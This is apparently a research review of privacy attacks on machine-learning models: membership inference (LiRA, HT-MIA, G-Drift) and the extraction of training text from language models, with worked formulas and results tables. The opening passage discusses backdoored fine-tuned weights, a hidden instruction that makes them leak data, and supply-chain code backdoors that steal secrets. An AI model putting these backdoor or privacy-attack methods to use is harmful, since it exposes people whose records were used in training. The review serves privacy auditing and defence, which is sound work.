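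*Privacy Backdoors*, the paper on membership inference, recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A checksum can expose a tampered copy of a well-known model, but it doesn't help if the attacker published the original.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a statistic calculated from the weights alone can identify one of the words in a trigger phrase. The statistic still worked in 22 of 26 tests against attackers who tried to disguise the relevant layers. The method might detect a secret instruction like Zhang and colleagues', but Feng and Tramèr's locking neurons have no trigger phrase to find.

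Zhang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning for longer to make the model forget the secret instruction, but this could make the leak worse. Differential privacy reduced the leak but often lowered the model's performance substantially.

Tampered weights may be less effective at capturing passwords and other random strings. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that such secrets are too rare in the data and don't follow predictable opening words. Their own attack instead uses malicious code supplied with the model. Their argument is convincing for attacks that prompt a model to repeat what it has memorized, but it applies less clearly to Feng and Tramèr's neurons, which copy whatever text activates them, including any password it contains.

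## Membership inference in overparameterized models

An attacker who can only query an honestly trained model can try to infer whose records were in its training data. Adding parameters without adding data tends to make this easier if the training procedure stays the same. But a wide network trained with early stopping can leak less than a narrow one of equal accuracy. Ordinary measures against overfitting also greatly weaken even the leading attack on image classifiers.

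### Guessing from the loss

Shokri and colleagues trained imitations of the target model on data they controlled, then trained a second model to recognise how the imitations behaved on records from their training data. With retail records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% against models from Google's training service and 74% against models from Amazon's.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, did almost as well by labelling a record a member if the model's loss on it was below a threshold. This works because training lowers the loss more on members than on other records.

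They also worked out how much overfitting gives away. They defined an attack's membership advantage as its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, so 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the loss can't exceed some number B, and an attacker labels each record a non-member with probability loss/B. The attack's advantage is then

(average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B

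If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, B is 1. A classifier that is right on all its training images and 92% of new ones therefore gives this attacker an advantage of 0.08. An attacker can learn more about membership from the size of the loss than from whether the answer was right. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a classifier with an accuracy gap of 8 points, the loss threshold was 60% accurate, which is an advantage of 0.2.

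Yet that attack could not confidently identify any members. It applied a single threshold to all records, although some are much harder than others. A clear photograph of a lorry may have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a blurred one may have a high loss even after training.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, compares each record with itself. It estimates how the model would treat that record in each case, then checks which case fits better:

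1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the record and half do not.
2. Ask each reference model for its probability p of the record's correct label, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a normal distribution, which neither p nor the loss does.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that did not.
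4. Calculate the same value for the target model.
5. Divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second. A higher ratio is stronger evidence of membership.

One set of reference models can serve for every record, as long as each record is in about half of the samples.

For a simple example, suppose the losses themselves are normal. A record's loss averages 2.0 when a model has trained on it and 2.5 when it hasn't, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both cases. The target model's loss is 2.1, which is 0.4 standard deviations from the first average and 1.6 from the second. The density of a normal distribution is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations from the average, so the ratio is

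e^(−0.08) / e^(−1.28) = e^1.2 ≈ 3.3

The observation favours membership by about 3.3 to 1. A single threshold would probably miss this record, because a loss of 2.1 means the model assigned the right answer a probability of only 12%.

With 256 reference models and an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 27.6% in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The loss threshold found none in either. On CIFAR-10, giving each record its own threshold raised the TPR from zero to 1.7%. Converting the probabilities and fitting normal distributions for each record raised it to 5.6%, and also querying flipped and shifted copies of each image, which the model had seen in training, raised it to 8.4%.

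A version that needs less computation trains only reference models that exclude the record, then measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. It identified 7.1% of the CIFAR-10 members.

### Why the average gap is a poor guide

Carlini and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to LiRA in both families they tested on CIFAR-10. These were plain convolutional networks with 16 to 64 filters and residual networks whose width varied tenfold. The amount of training data was fixed, so width, total parameters and parameters per example all rose together.

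Overfitting explained only part of the difference in leakage between models. Models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy tended to leak more, but some with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in the share of members that LiRA found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The gap is an average over all records, while an attack at a low false-positive rate depends on the few records that affect the model most. When the researchers added 1,000 deliberately mislabelled images to the training set, these were far easier to detect than typical images.

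Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, had already found records they could identify as members of the training set in models that barely overfitted. They searched 20,000 handwritten digits for outliers and picked 16 to attack. In about 74% of the models they tested, they could identify these images as members with 93% precision, meaning that 93% of the records they labelled as members were correctly labelled. Regularization did not reliably help. In 34% of models trained with a penalty on large weights, they could still identify one image with perfect precision. They attribute this to a record's "unique influence", an effect on the model that no other record would have reproduced. A model can show such effects even if it performs equally well overall on training data and new data.

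### A theorem about parameters per record

Tan and colleagues proved that more parameters mean more leakage in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each record has D independent, normally distributed features. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². The model is fitted to n records and uses only the first p features, with one parameter for each. Because p is greater than n, infinitely many settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly, and the one used is the one whose squared parameters have the smallest sum.

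The attacker sees a record's features and the model's prediction, but not the correct answer. With the correct answer, the attack would be trivial, because the model's error is exactly zero on every member and almost never zero on non-members. The attacker also knows how predictions are distributed for members and for non-members, and guesses whichever group is more likely. No test using the same information has a higher advantage.

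Both distributions are normal and centred on zero, so only their spread can give a member away. On a training record, the model returns the answer it was trained on, noise included. The variance is therefore that of the answers themselves, about 1 + σ², however many parameters the model has. On a new record, if D is much larger than p, the variance is about

(1 + σ²) / (p/n − 1)

As the number of features p grows, the model can fit the training data with smaller parameters. Their contributions add up to the right answer on a training record but largely cancel out on a new one, so predictions on new records shrink toward zero. A prediction far from zero therefore suggests that the record was in the training data.

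For a typical record, the theorem gives these advantages:

| Parameters per training record | Variance on new records ÷ variance on members | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

With fewer than two parameters per record, predictions are more spread out on new records than on training records, so the attacker reverses the test. Tan and colleagues consider this range less important because such models predict poorly and people rarely use them. Above two parameters per record, the attacker's advantage keeps rising towards 1.

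In this approximation, the advantage depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of training records, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the correct answer. An attacker who knows it can already identify every member once the model fits its data exactly, so extra parameters can't help them.

In three other settings, the researchers also found that the attacker's advantage rose with the number of parameters, once there were enough of them. In one, a hospital fits a curve to a patient's blood glucose readings, and the attacker tries to infer whether the patient visited at a particular time. Another uses a nonlinear model that passes the data through a layer of random ReLU neurons and trains only the weights after it. None of the three settings used a neural network with all its layers trained, and the researchers only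 hypothesized that the trend extends to deep networks.

Using fewer features protects members but makes the model less accurate. Tan and colleagues found that keeping all the features and adding noise to the predictions on new records gives essentially the same trade-off.

### When regularization makes leakage worse

In the same linear model with many more parameters than records, Tan and colleagues found that stronger ridge regularization never reduced the attacker's advantage and often increased it. Ridge regularization penalizes the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely and so might be expected to hide members. But the penalty shrinks predictions on both members and new records, and the two distributions become easier to tell apart.

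This result, too, applies only to an attacker who doesn't know the correct answer. If the attacker knows it, the model without a ridge penalty is already as vulnerable as possible, so adding the penalty can't make it more vulnerable.

In *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, Farokhi and Kaafar (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that regularization reduces leakage in convex models, including ridge regression. However, they measured how much the weights reveal about membership rather than what an attacker can learn from a single prediction. They also assumed that a computer rounds the weights, so a strong enough penalty could make models trained on different records identical. Tan and colleagues' attacker relies on the ratio between two variances, which does not change when both shrink by the same factor.

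### Comparing networks at equal accuracy

*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, by largely the same researchers, varied the width of three networks: a small one for shopping records, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a Transformer for translation. When training stopped at peak accuracy on held-out data, the wider networks were generally more accurate but also leaked more.

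They then controlled leakage by varying when they stopped training. Training for fewer epochs is a form of regularization, because the network has less time to fit individual examples. Wider networks had lower test error when they stopped every network at the same membership advantage, and a lower membership advantage when they stopped every network at the same test error.

Both findings can hold because a wide network learns general patterns faster, as well as having more capacity to memorize. Some imaginary figures illustrate this:

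| Network | Epochs | Test error | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Wide | 60 | 7% | 0.30 |
| Wide | 20 | 10% | 0.12 |

Width appears to harm privacy when we compare the first two rows, but to help when we compare the first and third. The first comparison applies to a developer who always trains for the highest accuracy, while one who needs only a certain accuracy can choose the second case. Finding more leakage from a larger model therefore doesn't show that the extra parameters caused it, unless the study also accounts for the larger model's better performance.

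In these experiments, the membership advantage could keep rising after the test error had levelled off, because the loss on training examples was still falling. Stopping training early can therefore limit the membership advantage without raising the test error.

The team found a similar benefit from extra parameters in logistic regression, a simple classifier, on data with a few informative features and many weak, irrelevant ones. This finding comes from solving the team's equations numerically, not from a proof. However, the team proved that with any fixed ridge penalty, even a single loss threshold eventually separates members from non-members perfectly as the number of parameters per example grows without limit. A developer who enlarges a model therefore has to choose the amount of regularization again.

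Width helped only at fairly low error rates, and the researchers do not claim that it always helps. They measured average advantage, not TPR at a low FPR, so the most unusual records may not have benefited.

### LiRA against better-trained models

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested how much of LiRA's success depends on overfitted target models and favourable assumptions. They kept LiRA's 256 reference models but trained the classifiers with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied image augmentation and dropout. In a further test, they fine-tuned a different network that had been pretrained on ImageNet.

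They also required the attacker to set the decision threshold using only the reference models. Earlier evaluations had usually set it using the target's own members and non-members, which a real attacker can't identify in advance. Finally, they calculated precision for cases where members are a minority of the candidates. If π is the share of candidates who are members,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

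Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members. With a TPR of 10.2% and an FPR of 0.1%, the attack correctly identifies 102 members but also labels 99 non-members as members, so about half of its positive results are wrong. Similarly, if one candidate in ten is a member, the single record's ratio of 3.3 to 1 raises its probability of membership only to 27%.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 when the attacker aimed for an FPR of 0.1%. The loss ratio is the average loss on test images divided by the average loss on training images.

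| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| Those measures and pretraining | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

The attacker can gain precision by targeting a much lower FPR, but then finds very few members. With a target FPR of 0.001%, precision at 1% membership was 67% for the second model and 49% for the third, but the attack found only 0.2% and 0.08% of their members, respectively.

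Better training did not always improve both privacy and accuracy. Without pretraining, the stronger measures lowered test accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on shopping records. The results with pretraining cover only the fine-tuning images, because the attack did not target the ImageNet images. An attacker may also have outside reasons to suspect that a particular person's data was used for training, in which case a 1% prior probability of membership is too low.

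Jebreel and colleagues also retrained the CIFAR-10 models 12 times with different random seeds, using the stronger measures against overfitting. At the strictest threshold, only 7.6% of the images that LiRA flagged in at least one run were flagged in all 12. The overall ranking of images by vulnerability was much more stable. An auditor therefore can't rely on one run to identify the records that need protection, but this instability doesn't make a released model safe.

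Across 41 training configurations, a higher loss ratio was associated with a higher TPR. The ratio can reveal a problem that is hard to see from accuracy alone. The original CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was only about six points lower on test images than on training images, but its loss was 71 times as high. The experiments did not vary model size separately, so they can't show whether large models need stronger regularization than small ones to reach the same ratio.

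### Estimating leakage from the weights alone

Training hundreds of reference models takes too much compute for many audits. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, looked for signs of privacy leakage in the weights instead. They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a table of numerical data, with widths from 512 to 4,096 and between one and eight hidden layers. They compared properties of the weight matrices with LiRA's success.

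One property was stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The amounts of stretching are the matrix's singular values, and stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the square of the largest. Singular values of 2, 2 and 2 give a stable rank of 3, while 2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 1.02.

Attacks had a higher AUC on networks with a higher stable rank, with a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on Volkert. The gap between training and test accuracy was a weaker predictor, at 0.68 and 0.54. Preen and Smith think stable rank mainly measured capacity, since larger matrices naturally have higher values. If so, the result is further evidence that larger networks leak more on average when the amount of data stays fixed.

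At an FPR of 0.1%, however, the relationship disappeared on CIFAR-10 and reversed on Volkert, with correlations of 0.02 and −0.44. Another property of the weights, combining the scale of the singular values with how quickly they decay, was a more consistent predictor at this FPR. But even together with the accuracy gap, it explained less than a fifth of the variation in TPR. The weights may help an auditor choose which models to test first, but they can't replace an attack such as LiRA for finding out whether a few people's records are exposed.

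## Membership inference against language models of different sizes

Larger language models leak more about which texts they trained on if the amount of training data stays the same. In pre-training, developers usually increase the amount of data along with the model's size. Leakage then shows no steady trend with size, and even an attack that uses a great deal of computation is only moderately successful. Proving that a model trained on a collection of documents is much easier than proving that it trained on one of them. Fine-tuned models can be much more vulnerable because their datasets are small and the attacker can often compare them with the public model they started from.

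### LiRA on thousands of language models

LiRA compares the target model with reference models that did and did not train on a given record. Using it against a language model requires repeating the pre-training many times, so most researchers either attacked very small models or used weaker attacks that need no reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this pre-training for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a large collection of web pages.

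For each experiment, they gathered twice as many examples as they needed and trained every model on a random half, so members and non-members came from the same source. They used 128 reference models per attack because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

In one experiment, models of ten sizes each trained once on about 8.3 million examples, or 3.4 billion tokens. The share of members that LiRA identified rose steadily with model size. The team repeated the attack 16 times at each size, and the results varied more for larger models, especially at low false-positive rates. Because the data stayed fixed, the number of tokens per parameter fell from about 330 in the smallest model to 3.3 in the largest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a model's total size from the effect of its size relative to its data.

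In another experiment, the team gave every model 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla recipe, and again trained for one epoch:

| Parameters | Training examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
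| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues expected the AUC to be roughly equal across model sizes because the ratio of data to parameters was the same for every model. Instead, as the models got larger, the AUC rose, fell sharply at 489 million parameters, recovered and fell again. They have no firm explanation. The 489-million-parameter design itself is probably not unusually private, because its AUC fit the rising trend when every model was trained on the same amount of data.

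Training settings may account for some of the variation. In a separate run, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 after one epoch on the same amount of data, compared with 0.678 in the table. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to a very different learning rate and to chance variation between runs. The difference, about 0.1, is two thirds of the range between the highest and lowest AUCs in the table. The table is therefore not good evidence that billion-parameter models are safer than smaller ones, or that still larger models would be safer.

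### More passes through the data

Repeating the data had a much clearer effect than changing the model's size:

| Parameters | Training examples | Epochs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 1 | 0.573 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 million | 0.5 million | 1 | 0.604 |
| 140 million | 0.5 million | 2 | 0.864 |
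| 140 million | 0.5 million | 3 | 0.944 |

The two 44-million-parameter models processed the same number of tokens, but one trained on half as many examples for two epochs. A 140-million-parameter model trained on half a million examples went from weak to severe leakage in one extra epoch, and the attack was almost perfect after 13 epochs. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack on the 44-million-parameter model did slightly worse after the model's second epoch than after its first.

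A model trained on few tokens per parameter can still leak little if it sees each token only once. The team trained 140-million-parameter models for one epoch on datasets of different sizes. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million examples and was below 0.7 for both the smallest dataset (50,000 examples) and the largest (10 million). One pass through 50,000 examples takes fewer than 400 training steps at the team's batch size, which may be too few for the model to learn much about any of them.

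### Verdicts that depend on the order of training

A membership inference attack can score well on average and still be unreliable on individual texts. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same half a million examples, changing only the order of the examples. They attacked every copy with the same reference models. The AUC varied little across the copies, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

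The verdicts on individual examples changed far more. The team measured this with the flip rate, the chance that two copies of the model lead to different verdicts on the same example. If LiRA flags an example for a share q of the copies, the flip rate is about 2q(1 − q). It is zero when every copy leads to the same verdict and 0.5 when the verdicts split evenly.

At a false-positive rate of 2%, LiRA's verdicts on 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Another 21% of members had flip rates of at least 0.4, meaning LiRA flagged them in roughly 28% to 72% of the copies. The problem persisted at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, where about 15% of the correct identifications were of examples with coin-flip verdicts. Verdicts were less stable at 302 million parameters than at 140 million.

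Forgetting during training may be part of the reason. Examples that came late in training were easier to identify than those that came early, so reordering the data changes which examples are exposed. Longer texts and texts with unusual words were also easier to identify.

This instability matters most for someone who wants to use a verdict as evidence. A positive verdict may be correct and still depend on a chance ordering that neither side can check. LiRA made many errors even among the examples it scored highest. Of the top 1,000 for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, and none of the 1,000 was easy to extract.

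### A formula based on tokens per parameter

Morris and colleagues estimated that models can store 3.6 bits per parameter. They also fitted a formula for the success of the simpler loss-threshold attack. They scored the attack with F1, which combines precision P and the true-positive rate R as 2PR / (P + R). With equal numbers of members and non-members, random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

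Their formula can be written as

F1 = 0.5 + 0.67 / (1 + e^(0.034 · (r − 33.14)))

Here r is the size of the dataset divided by the capacity of the model. The published version inverts this fraction. With capacity on top, F1 would approach 1 as the dataset grew, whereas Morris and colleagues state that it falls to 0.5. Their fitted constants also match the dataset sizes in their tests only if r is about 15.6 times the number of tokens per parameter, where 15.6 is the number of bits needed to pick one token from GPT-2's vocabulary.

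At 7 tokens per parameter, for example, r is about 109, so the exponent is 0.034 × 76 ≈ 2.6 and the predicted F1 is 0.55. At 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted F1 is 0.50005.

Morris and colleagues tested the formula by choosing three target scores, calculating how much data should produce each one, and training models of two sizes:

| Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters |
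|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The larger model has nearly thirteen times as many parameters, but their scores were similar whenever the two models had the same number of tokens per parameter. This is good evidence that this ratio matters more than total size for this attack. The formula is less accurate in the middle of its range, where it overestimated the smaller model's score by 9 points.

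Every large model whose token ratio appears in this report's earlier tables had at least 20 training tokens per parameter, so the formula implies that a loss threshold is useless against the average text in their training data. LiRA does better because it allows for the difficulty of each text, with an AUC of up to 0.699 at exactly 20 tokens per parameter. The formula also has no term for the number of epochs, which made a large difference in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, and it describes average texts instead of the most exposed ones.

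### Why earlier attacks seemed to work

Some published attacks on large pre-trained models reportedly reached AUCs of around 0.8 without reference models, but many of these results came from flawed tests. Researchers rarely know exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so they treated texts from before its training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members.

When a benchmark's members and non-members come from different dates, they differ in more than membership. If a model's training data ends in 2023, an article about the 2024 Olympics can be identified as a non-member without querying the model. New names and subjects can also raise the model's loss, so an attack that measures only how familiar a text is to the model will appear to detect membership. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Das and colleagues,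 whose simple classifiers beat the published attacks on several such benchmarks without using the model.

Banaei and colleagues built a test without this flaw. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released its training data, its code and intermediate versions of the model. After pre-training on 4 trillion tokens, the model went through a further stage of 50 billion tokens called mid-training. The researchers repeated that stage with a small change:

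1. They collected documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.
2. They arranged these into 7,814 pairs, matching the two documents in each pair by source, length and how hard the original model found them to predict.
3. They tossed a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert into the training data and which to hold out.
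4. They compared the new model with the institute's own version, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the 0.135% of tokens they replaced.

Their main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and that they inserted once. Attacks that used only the new model did little better than guessing. A plain loss score had an AUC of 0.519, and the best of these attacks reached 0.566. None found more than 1.6% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

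A difference in file format could have made membership inference look much more successful than it was. In one group of papers, the researchers inserted some as LaTeX source and held out others as text taken from PDFs. The institute's model, which had trained on neither set, separated the two with an AUC of 0.84. This apparent success disappeared when the researchers put both sets in the same format.

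### One document compared with a collection

A single training pass over a document lowered the model's average loss on it by 0.022 per token relative to its held-out partner, which corresponds to making each token about 2% more probable. In 85% of pairs, loss fell more on the inserted document than on its partner.

But the improvement varied so much between documents that an attacker could rarely use it to identify a member with confidence. Banaei and colleagues used the institute's version as an almost ideal reference model, which no real attacker would have. The AUC was 0.767, yet the attack found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that threshold, if 5% of the candidate documents were members, only 17% of the documents it flagged would be members.

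With a separate threshold for each source, the attack identified 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Training had lowered the loss by a similar amount on both, but the scores of the StackExchange posts, which are short and formulaic, varied less. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised the overall detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%, or to 31% with a separate threshold for each source.

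Averaging over many documents removes much of the random variation. Suppose d is the average difference between the two documents in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting training, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is approximately

n = ((1.64 + 0.84) / d)²

The two numbers in the brackets are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The average difference was 0.0221 and the standard deviation 0.0309, so d is about 0.71. This gives n ≈ 12.2, which rounds up to 13 pairs. In repeated random draws of 13 pairs from the results, the test detected training in 81% of cases.

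A weaker reference model makes the attack less accurate and increases the number of pairs needed:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public version from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same training recipe and data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same data and order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

An attacker who could repeat the training recipe would therefore do almost as well as one with the ideal reference. Repeating the recipe is realistic only for an unusually open model such as OLMo 2, because most developers don't publish their training data.

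Adding more documents does not correct for a poor comparison group. The held-out arXiv papers also became easier for the model to predict, because it had trained on other arXiv papers. Their loss fell by 0.042 per token, almost twice the extra drop from training on a particular paper. In one check, the researchers compared 13 held-out arXiv papers with StackExchange posts that the model had also not trained on. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A publisher who wants to show that a developer used its books would need similar books that the developer definitely did not use, and these may be hard to find.

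Repetition also makes individual documents easier to detect. The fall in loss was almost exactly proportional to the number of times an arXiv paper appeared in the data, from one copy to 32. The detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one.

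The model also forgot much of what it learned from a single copy. Papers and pages from early in mid-training kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end, yet they were about as easy to detect in the finished model as later ones. The learning rate fell to zero over the stage, so later documents had a smaller initial effect, which roughly offset the forgetting. Hayes and colleagues found that late examples were more exposed, perhaps because the learning rate in their training runs fell only to a tenth of its peak.

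The researchers then turned both models into chatbots using the institute's full recipe for further training, and 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC for single documents fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

OLMo 2 1B had trained on roughly 4,000 tokens per parameter before the experiment began. A measurable trace can therefore remain even when a model is very small relative to its data. The experiment covered only one model size, so it does not show whether the trace would be stronger in a larger model.

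### Attacks on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning helps an attacker because the dataset is usually small and the original model is often public. The attacker can use the original model as a reference and look for texts on which fine-tuning improved the predictions by an unusual amount.

Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, look for this improvement only where prediction is difficult. Both models already predict easy tokens well, so those tokens reveal little about membership. Their attack, HT-MIA, works as follows:

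1. Run the text through the fine-tuned model and the original, recording the probability that each assigns to every token.
2. Select the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gave the lowest probabilities. The attack uses a fifth of the text, but never fewer than 20 tokens or more than 30 unless the text itself is shorter.
3. Count the share of these tokens to which the fine-tuned model gave a higher probability than the original did.
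4. Label the text a member if that share is above a threshold.

If fine-tuning improved the prediction of 16 of the 20 hardest tokens in a 100-token text, the text's score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the size of each improvement, so one unusual token can't dominate it.

Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned each model for one epoch on half of a dataset and used the other half as non-members, which avoids the problem with dates. Asclepius and Clinical Notes are collections of medical notes, and IMDB contains film reviews.

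| Dataset and measure | GPT-2 | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asclepius, AUC | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Asclepius, TPR at 1% FPR | 1.8% | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| Clinical Notes, AUC | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Clinical Notes, TPR at 1% FPR | 5.2% | 38.4% | 42.5% |
| Wikipedia, AUC | – | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| IMDB, AUC | – | 0.95 | 0.92 |

On Asclepius, the true-positive rates were similar to those for a single pass in mid-training, where the attack found 3.8% of members, or 8.8% after adjusting for noise. On Clinical Notes, the rates were far higher for the two newer models, and even a plain loss threshold found 31% of the members of Llama 3.2 1B's fine-tuning set at a false-positive rate of 1%. The weak results on pre-trained models are therefore little reassurance for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient notes.

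Jawad and colleagues suggest that the larger models leaked more than GPT-2 because they could memorize more. That is plausible, but GPT-2 is also much older and comes from a different family, which might also explain the difference. Of the two newer models, the smaller had the higher AUC on three of the four datasets, while the larger had the higher true-positive rate on both sets of medical notes. The team also fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but at a fifth of the small models' learning rate, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of size either.

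HT-MIA needs a reference model that divides text into the same tokens as the target model, and it needs the probability of every token, which many commercial services do not provide. It beat seven older methods on three of the four datasets, but often did worse than two other attacks from 2026, particularly at low false-positive rates.

### Testing how a model reacts to a gradient step

An attacker who has the weights can go beyond the model's probabilities and examine how it responds to a small amount of extra training. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, do this by training the model briefly in the wrong direction. They take one step that raises the loss on a question and its answer:

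θ′ = θ + η · ∇ℓ(x, y)

This step adds the gradient, which ordinary training subtracts. Before and after the step, the researchers record the model's loss on the answer, its raw score for the correct token, and the component of its internal vector along a fixed random direction. They also record how far the whole vector moved. A simple classifier, trained on examples the researchers have already labelled as members or non-members, then uses these seven measurements to predict membership.

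They expected the step to disturb the model's internal representation of unfamiliar examples in a less orderly way. On one model, the length along the random direction did change less for members, by an average of 0.33 on a normalized scale versus 0.51 for non-members. The changes in loss were almost identical, at 0.302 for members and 0.300 for non-members.

The attack's AUC ranged from 0.90 to 0.9998 on three fine-tuned models with about 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. These scores are hard to interpret because the non-members were not a random sample of the same questions and answers. Some non-members concerned events after the model's pre-training, and others paired a question with a wrong answer. If the members include "What is the capital of France? Paris" and the non-members include the same kind of question with a false answer, a classifier can succeed by detecting which answers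 the model represents as correct. Such a classifier would mislabel true, familiar facts as members even when they were not in the fine-tuning data.

The gradient step also contributed little to the attack on the Llama model. When Ranjan and colleagues removed every measurement taken after the step, the AUC fell only from 0.960 to 0.950, so most of the information that separated the two groups was available from the unmodified model.

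Larger models were not consistently easier to attack in this experiment. The 4-billion-parameter model had the highest AUC on questions about authors and the lowest on questions about world facts. The three models came from different developers, and each test set contained only about 200 examples, so small differences between the scores mean little.

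## Extracting training text from models of different sizes

An attacker who gives a language model the start of a training passage can sometimes get the rest word for word. Among models trained on the same data, larger ones reproduce more of it. But a model's size often matters less than the number of times a text appears in the training data, and models rarely reproduce ordinary text that appears only once. Attackers can recover more by combining several models or prompts. Researchers have extracted some popular books almost whole from large models.

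### What counts as extraction

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines extractable text in a way that many later studies use. A passage s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token text followed by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with that text. The model must use greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. This is called discoverable extraction, because a tester who has the training data can look up the right prompt.

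Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It misses text that the model would sometimes produce if it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. The probabilistic definition counts the attempts needed. A passage is (n, p)-extractable if n attempts have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

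1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a secret has four tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 40%, 90%, 90% and 90%. One random attempt then produces the secret 29% of the time. If the model gives a wrong first token a probability of 45%, greedy decoding always fails, but seven random attempts have a 91% chance of producing the secret at least once.

Longer passages require much better predictions. If a model assigns a probability of 90% to each token in a 50-token passage, about one attempt in 200 reproduces the whole passage. At 99% per token, about 60% of attempts succeed.

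### Larger models in the same family

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on a public 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Because a random sample of the Pile would contain hardly any highly repeated passages, the researchers picked equal numbers of passages at each level of repetition, up to about 900 copies, and at a range of lengths. They prompted the models with all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether the output matched those 50 exactly.

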